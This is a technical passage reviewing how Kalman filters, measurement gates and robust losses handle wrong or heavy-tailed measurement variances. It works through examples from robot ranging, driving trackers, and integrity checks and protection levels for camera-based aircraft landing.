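A filter's reported error can be wrong even when R is correct. Many perception measurements depend nonlinearly on the quantity of interest, as a pixel position does on the camera's pose, so the filters use approximations. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024) argue in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* that these filters tend to underestimate their error. The filter computes its gain as if the approximations were exact, then reports the error that the best possible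 gain would have achieved. Their proof assumes that the approximations are right on average, and they give a counterexample in which the filter overestimates its error. The problem gets worse as sensors improve, because the approximation error then makes up more of the total. Their remedy recomputes the effect of the gain after each update and undoes harmful updates.

### Gating

A single gross error can pull a Kalman filter arbitrarily far, so many trackers test each measurement before using it. A three-sigma gate rejects a measurement if

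$$|y-x| > 3\sqrt{P+R} .$$

The equivalent for several coordinates is a chi-square test. The tutorial *Robust Estimation and Applications in Robotics* (Bosse, Agamennoni and Gilitschenski, 2016) describes a version that rejects measurements outside the ellipsoid that should contain, for example, 99% of them.

With correct variances, a three-sigma gate rejects 0.3% of valid measurements. If the stated standard deviation is 0.5 m and the true one is 1.2 m, it rejects about 3%. As the variance P of the filter's estimate shrinks, the gate narrows towards ±1.5 m and the share of valid measurements rejected rises towards 21%. If the estimate has also drifted 3 m from the truth, the gate rejects 89% of the valid measurements that could correct it.

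With a stated deviation of 3 m, the gate extends 9.5 m on each side, so a gross error of 8 m usually passes. One such error moves the estimate by only 0.8 m because the gain is small. But an error that persists, such as a glass door the network misplaces in every frame, passes each time and has moved the estimate by 4.6 m after twelve frames.

Gating also affects whether a network should predict the variance of the inlier noise or of the total error. Suppose the measurement errors follow the contaminated sample from earlier, with 10% of them at ±10, and the prior variance is again 1.

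| Stated deviation | Gate | Gross errors accepted | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (inlier noise) | none | all | 1.72 |
| 1.0 (inlier noise) | three sigma | almost none | 0.75 |
| 3.3 (total error) | none | all | 0.96 |
| 3.3 (total error) | three sigma | 64% | 0.98 |

A plain Kalman filter should receive the total error, and a filter with a gate should receive the inlier noise. Giving a plain filter the inlier noise is worse than discarding every measurement, which would leave the error at 1. The gate works this well only because the gross errors are so large. If they were 3 instead of 10, the gate would accept about nine in ten of them.

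Bosse and colleagues object to rejecting measurements because it discards information and because outliers are hard to identify in high-dimensional data. They favour methods that gradually reduce the influence of a suspicious measurement, so that the program can reassess the measurement as it refines the estimate.

### Filters that limit large innovations

The Huber loss is a common way to do this. It is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so the pull of a measurement stops growing beyond a threshold. Yang and Boyd (2025) build a filter on it in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*. For a single directly measured quantity, the simplest version is

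$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K\,\text{clip}(y-x), \qquad \text{with the clip at } \pm\lambda\sqrt{R} .$$

This version can't distinguish a bad measurement from a sudden real movement. A second iteration also limits the pull towards the predicted position, which helps the filter follow abrupt changes.

Yang and Boyd tested the robust filter on a simulated vehicle. For 10% of the measurements, the noise had ten times the usual standard deviation, and the vehicle received occasional strong pushes. The root mean square error was 4.55 for the ordinary Kalman filter, 3.43 for the robust filter with one iteration and 3.19 with two. When they removed the outliers, the ordinary filter's error was 1.40 and the two-iteration filter's was 1.50, about 7% higher. They chose the thresholds by how well the filter predicted the next measurement, which requires no ground truth.

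The filter received the exact inlier noise in these tests, so they don't show what happens when R is wrong, but the distance example gives some idea. Suppose the stated deviation is 0.5 m, the true deviation is 1.2 m, and λ is 1.8, the value chosen for the vehicle. The one-iteration filter then has a real error of 0.82 m, compared with 0.98 m without clipping, because clipping partly offsets the excessive gain. But if the true deviation is 0.5 m, as stated, the same clipping raises the real error from 0.45 to 0.62 m. The filter reports 0.45 m in every case, since Yang and Boyd leave the variance update unchanged.

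A different design also adjusts the reported variance. Liu (2026), in *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise*, extends a filter that gives each measurement a weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+(y-x)^2/(c^2R)}, \qquad \frac{1}{P_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{w}{R} .$$

Suppose the stated deviation is 0.5 m and a measurement differs from the estimate by 5 m. With c = 2, this filter moves the estimate by 0.67 m and reports an error of 0.93 m. The clipped filter moves it by a similar 0.72 m but reports an error of only 0.45 m. A planner that sets its safety distance from the reported error would therefore keep a much smaller distance with the clipped filter.

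Liu points out that such weights also slow the filter's response when the object really has moved. The extension therefore increases the predicted variance P after surprising measurements. Liu simulates an object moving in a plane and presents the results only as plots.

### Estimating the noise along with the position

If the stated variance may be wrong, a program can try to estimate it from the measurements themselves. Hadji-Thomas, Stirling and Forbes (2026) do this in *ARC* by repeating three steps:

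1. Estimate the robot's whole path, giving less weight to measurements with large residuals.
2. Estimate the measurement covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of residuals, again with smaller weights for the larger ones.
3. Fit the shape of Barron's adaptive loss, which determines the weights, to the current residuals.

Choosing a tight subset gives the covariance estimate a breakdown point of up to 50%. ARC processes a complete recording rather than one measurement at a time, so it doesn't directly replace a Kalman filter on a moving robot. It also assumes the covariance of the robot's motion is known.

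Hadji-Thomas and colleagues first simulated a robot that measured its distance to nine radio anchors. They added positive errors, averaging 2.5 inlier standard deviations, to between 0 and 50% of the measurements, and ran 30 trials at each level. ARC's position error and covariance error stayed nearly flat over the whole range. Both errors grew steadily with the squared-error loss. The Cauchy loss kept the covariance fairly accurate, but its position error grew.

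A wheeled robot then drove along ten indoor paths, six of them among metal obstacles that blocked or reflected the radio signals. A motion capture system recorded its true positions. The inlier noise, estimated from the four paths without obstacles, had a standard deviation of 0.16 m.

| Loss | Estimated deviation with obstacles | Position error without obstacles | Position error with obstacles |
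|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.28 m | 0.081 m | 0.118 m |
| Smooth absolute error | 0.20 m | 0.085 m | 0.098 m |
| Cauchy | 0.11 m | 0.107 m | 0.107 m |
| ARC | 0.16 m | 0.081 m | 0.097 m |

ARC recovered the inlier noise almost exactly, while the Cauchy loss underestimated it by about 30%. A loss chosen to protect against outliers can therefore cause overconfidence. The underestimate may arise because the Cauchy weights also reduce the contribution of ordinary measurements in the tails. Without a correction, averaging squared residuals with these weights gives a standard deviation 0.73 times the true value on clean Gaussian data, which would be 0.12 m here. This explanation doesn't account for why the covariance looked accurate in the simulation.

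In the table reported by Hadji-Thomas and colleagues, a better covariance improved the error bars more than the position estimates. This only weakly supports their conclusion that recovering the inlier covariance is critical for reliable position estimates. The smooth absolute error overestimated the deviation by a quarter, yet its average position error was only a millimetre larger than ARC's, and it was more accurate than ARC on three of the six cluttered paths.

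These measurements came from radio ranging, not from a neural network, and ARC fitted one noise level to each run. The same approach might work for estimating one correction factor for all of a depth network's per-pixel variances, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Where driving systems get their variances

Some driving trackers set the measurement variance without a variance head. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) estimates one covariance from training-set statistics, replacing an earlier tracker's hand-picked values. The tracker therefore uses the same measurement noise for a distant, half-hidden car as for a near one in full view. *Easy-Poly* (2025) weights each update by the detector's confidence score and adjusts the measurement covariance according to the size of the residual. A confidence score can indicate which boxes deserve more weight,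 but it doesn't measure their error in metres.

*CDKF-Track* (2026), a tracker for cars that share their detections, learns the gain from data, so its update doesn't need a stated measurement noise. A gate of the kind described above would still need one.

### Variances in vision-based landing

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses learned variances more directly, in a system for landing aircraft by camera. A network locates the four corners of a runway and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver then finds the aircraft pose that best fits the corners, giving less weight to coordinates with larger variances. To check that pose, the program uses it to project the known corners into the image and adds up the squared differences from the predicted corners, each divided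 by its variance. If the sum is too large, no plausible pose fits the predictions, and the program raises an alert. Satellite navigation uses the same kind of check to find faulty satellite signals.

The four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. The effect of a wrong variance then has a simple form. If the threshold should give a false alarm rate of p and every standard deviation is too small by a factor k, the actual rate is

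$$p^{1/k^2} .$$

For an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the actual rate is 0.8% at k = 1.2 and 30% at k = 2.4. Standard deviations that are 20% too large lower the rate to 0.005%, but the check then also misses more real faults. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects correctly, but then contradict their analysis by saying that slight underconfidence keeps the check more sensitive and causes more false alarms.

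On 1,261 validation images, the errors were close to the predicted Gaussians. The network was slightly overconfident, and Valentin and colleagues suggest enlarging each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. The loss printed in their paper may partly explain the overconfidence, because it gives the log-variance term twice the weight it has in the Gaussian NLL. Minimising that loss would make the standard deviations 29% too small. Correcting them would then take a 41% enlargement rather than 20%, so the printed formula may contain a typing error.

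One test of the check moved the far end of the runway by 184 m, imitating a mistake the network had made. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones. It fails if the errors shift all the corners together in a way that matches another possible pose, since the predictions then fit that pose well.

Klushyn and colleagues also apply their keypoint distributions to landing. They offer the Gaussian calibration, despite its poorer fit, because programs that combine sensor data usually take a covariance as input. This loses the information about heavy tails, unless the receiving program handles gross errors separately.

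### What aviation requires of an error bound

Aviation formally requires this separate treatment. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) explains that standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Federal Aviation Administration make integrity, the probability that a system is either working correctly or marked as unavailable, an operational requirement. Navigation systems enforce it with a protection level, an upper bound on the position error that must hold with a specified probability even if a fault has gone undetected. When the protection level exceeds the limit for the operation, the crew or autopilot has to rely on other instruments.

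For the runway system, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues derive a bound for each direction of the form

$$\text{PL} = g\,\ell + k\,\sigma .$$

In the first term, ℓ is the size of fault that the check could still miss at the permitted rate, and g converts it into the largest resulting pose error. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the estimated pose. Both terms are proportional to the standard deviation predicted for the keypoints. If the network predicts 1 pixel and the true value is 2.4 pixels, the whole bound is 2.4 times too small. The paper's example allows ordinary noise to exceed its term once in 200,000 cases, but with this error, noise would exceed it about once in 17.

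The bounds are wide even with correct variances. In a simulation 1 km from the runway, with four corners and a deviation of 1 pixel, the bound along the flight path was over 400 m. It fell below 26 m with 30 keypoints. Wide bounds create pressure to state smaller variances, which would make the system available more often but less safe.

The bound also requires a fault rate for the network. Satellite navigation has monitoring records for this, but keypoint networks have nothing comparable, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that one keypoint in 10,000 is faulty and that faults are independent. A given pair would then fail together once in 100 million images. Independence is doubtful, because a network that misplaces the far end of a runway, as in the 184 m example, moves two corners at once. The method needs at least five keypoints to cover double faults, so it can't cover them with only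 four corners.

They state that operational use would require a limit on the real fault rate and validation of the network's calibration. Valentin and colleagues also call for validation across diverse operating conditions before full regulatory compliance. They cite machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and a German specification on uncertainty quantification, DIN SPEC 92005, but give no numerical requirement from either for how accurate a predicted variance must be.
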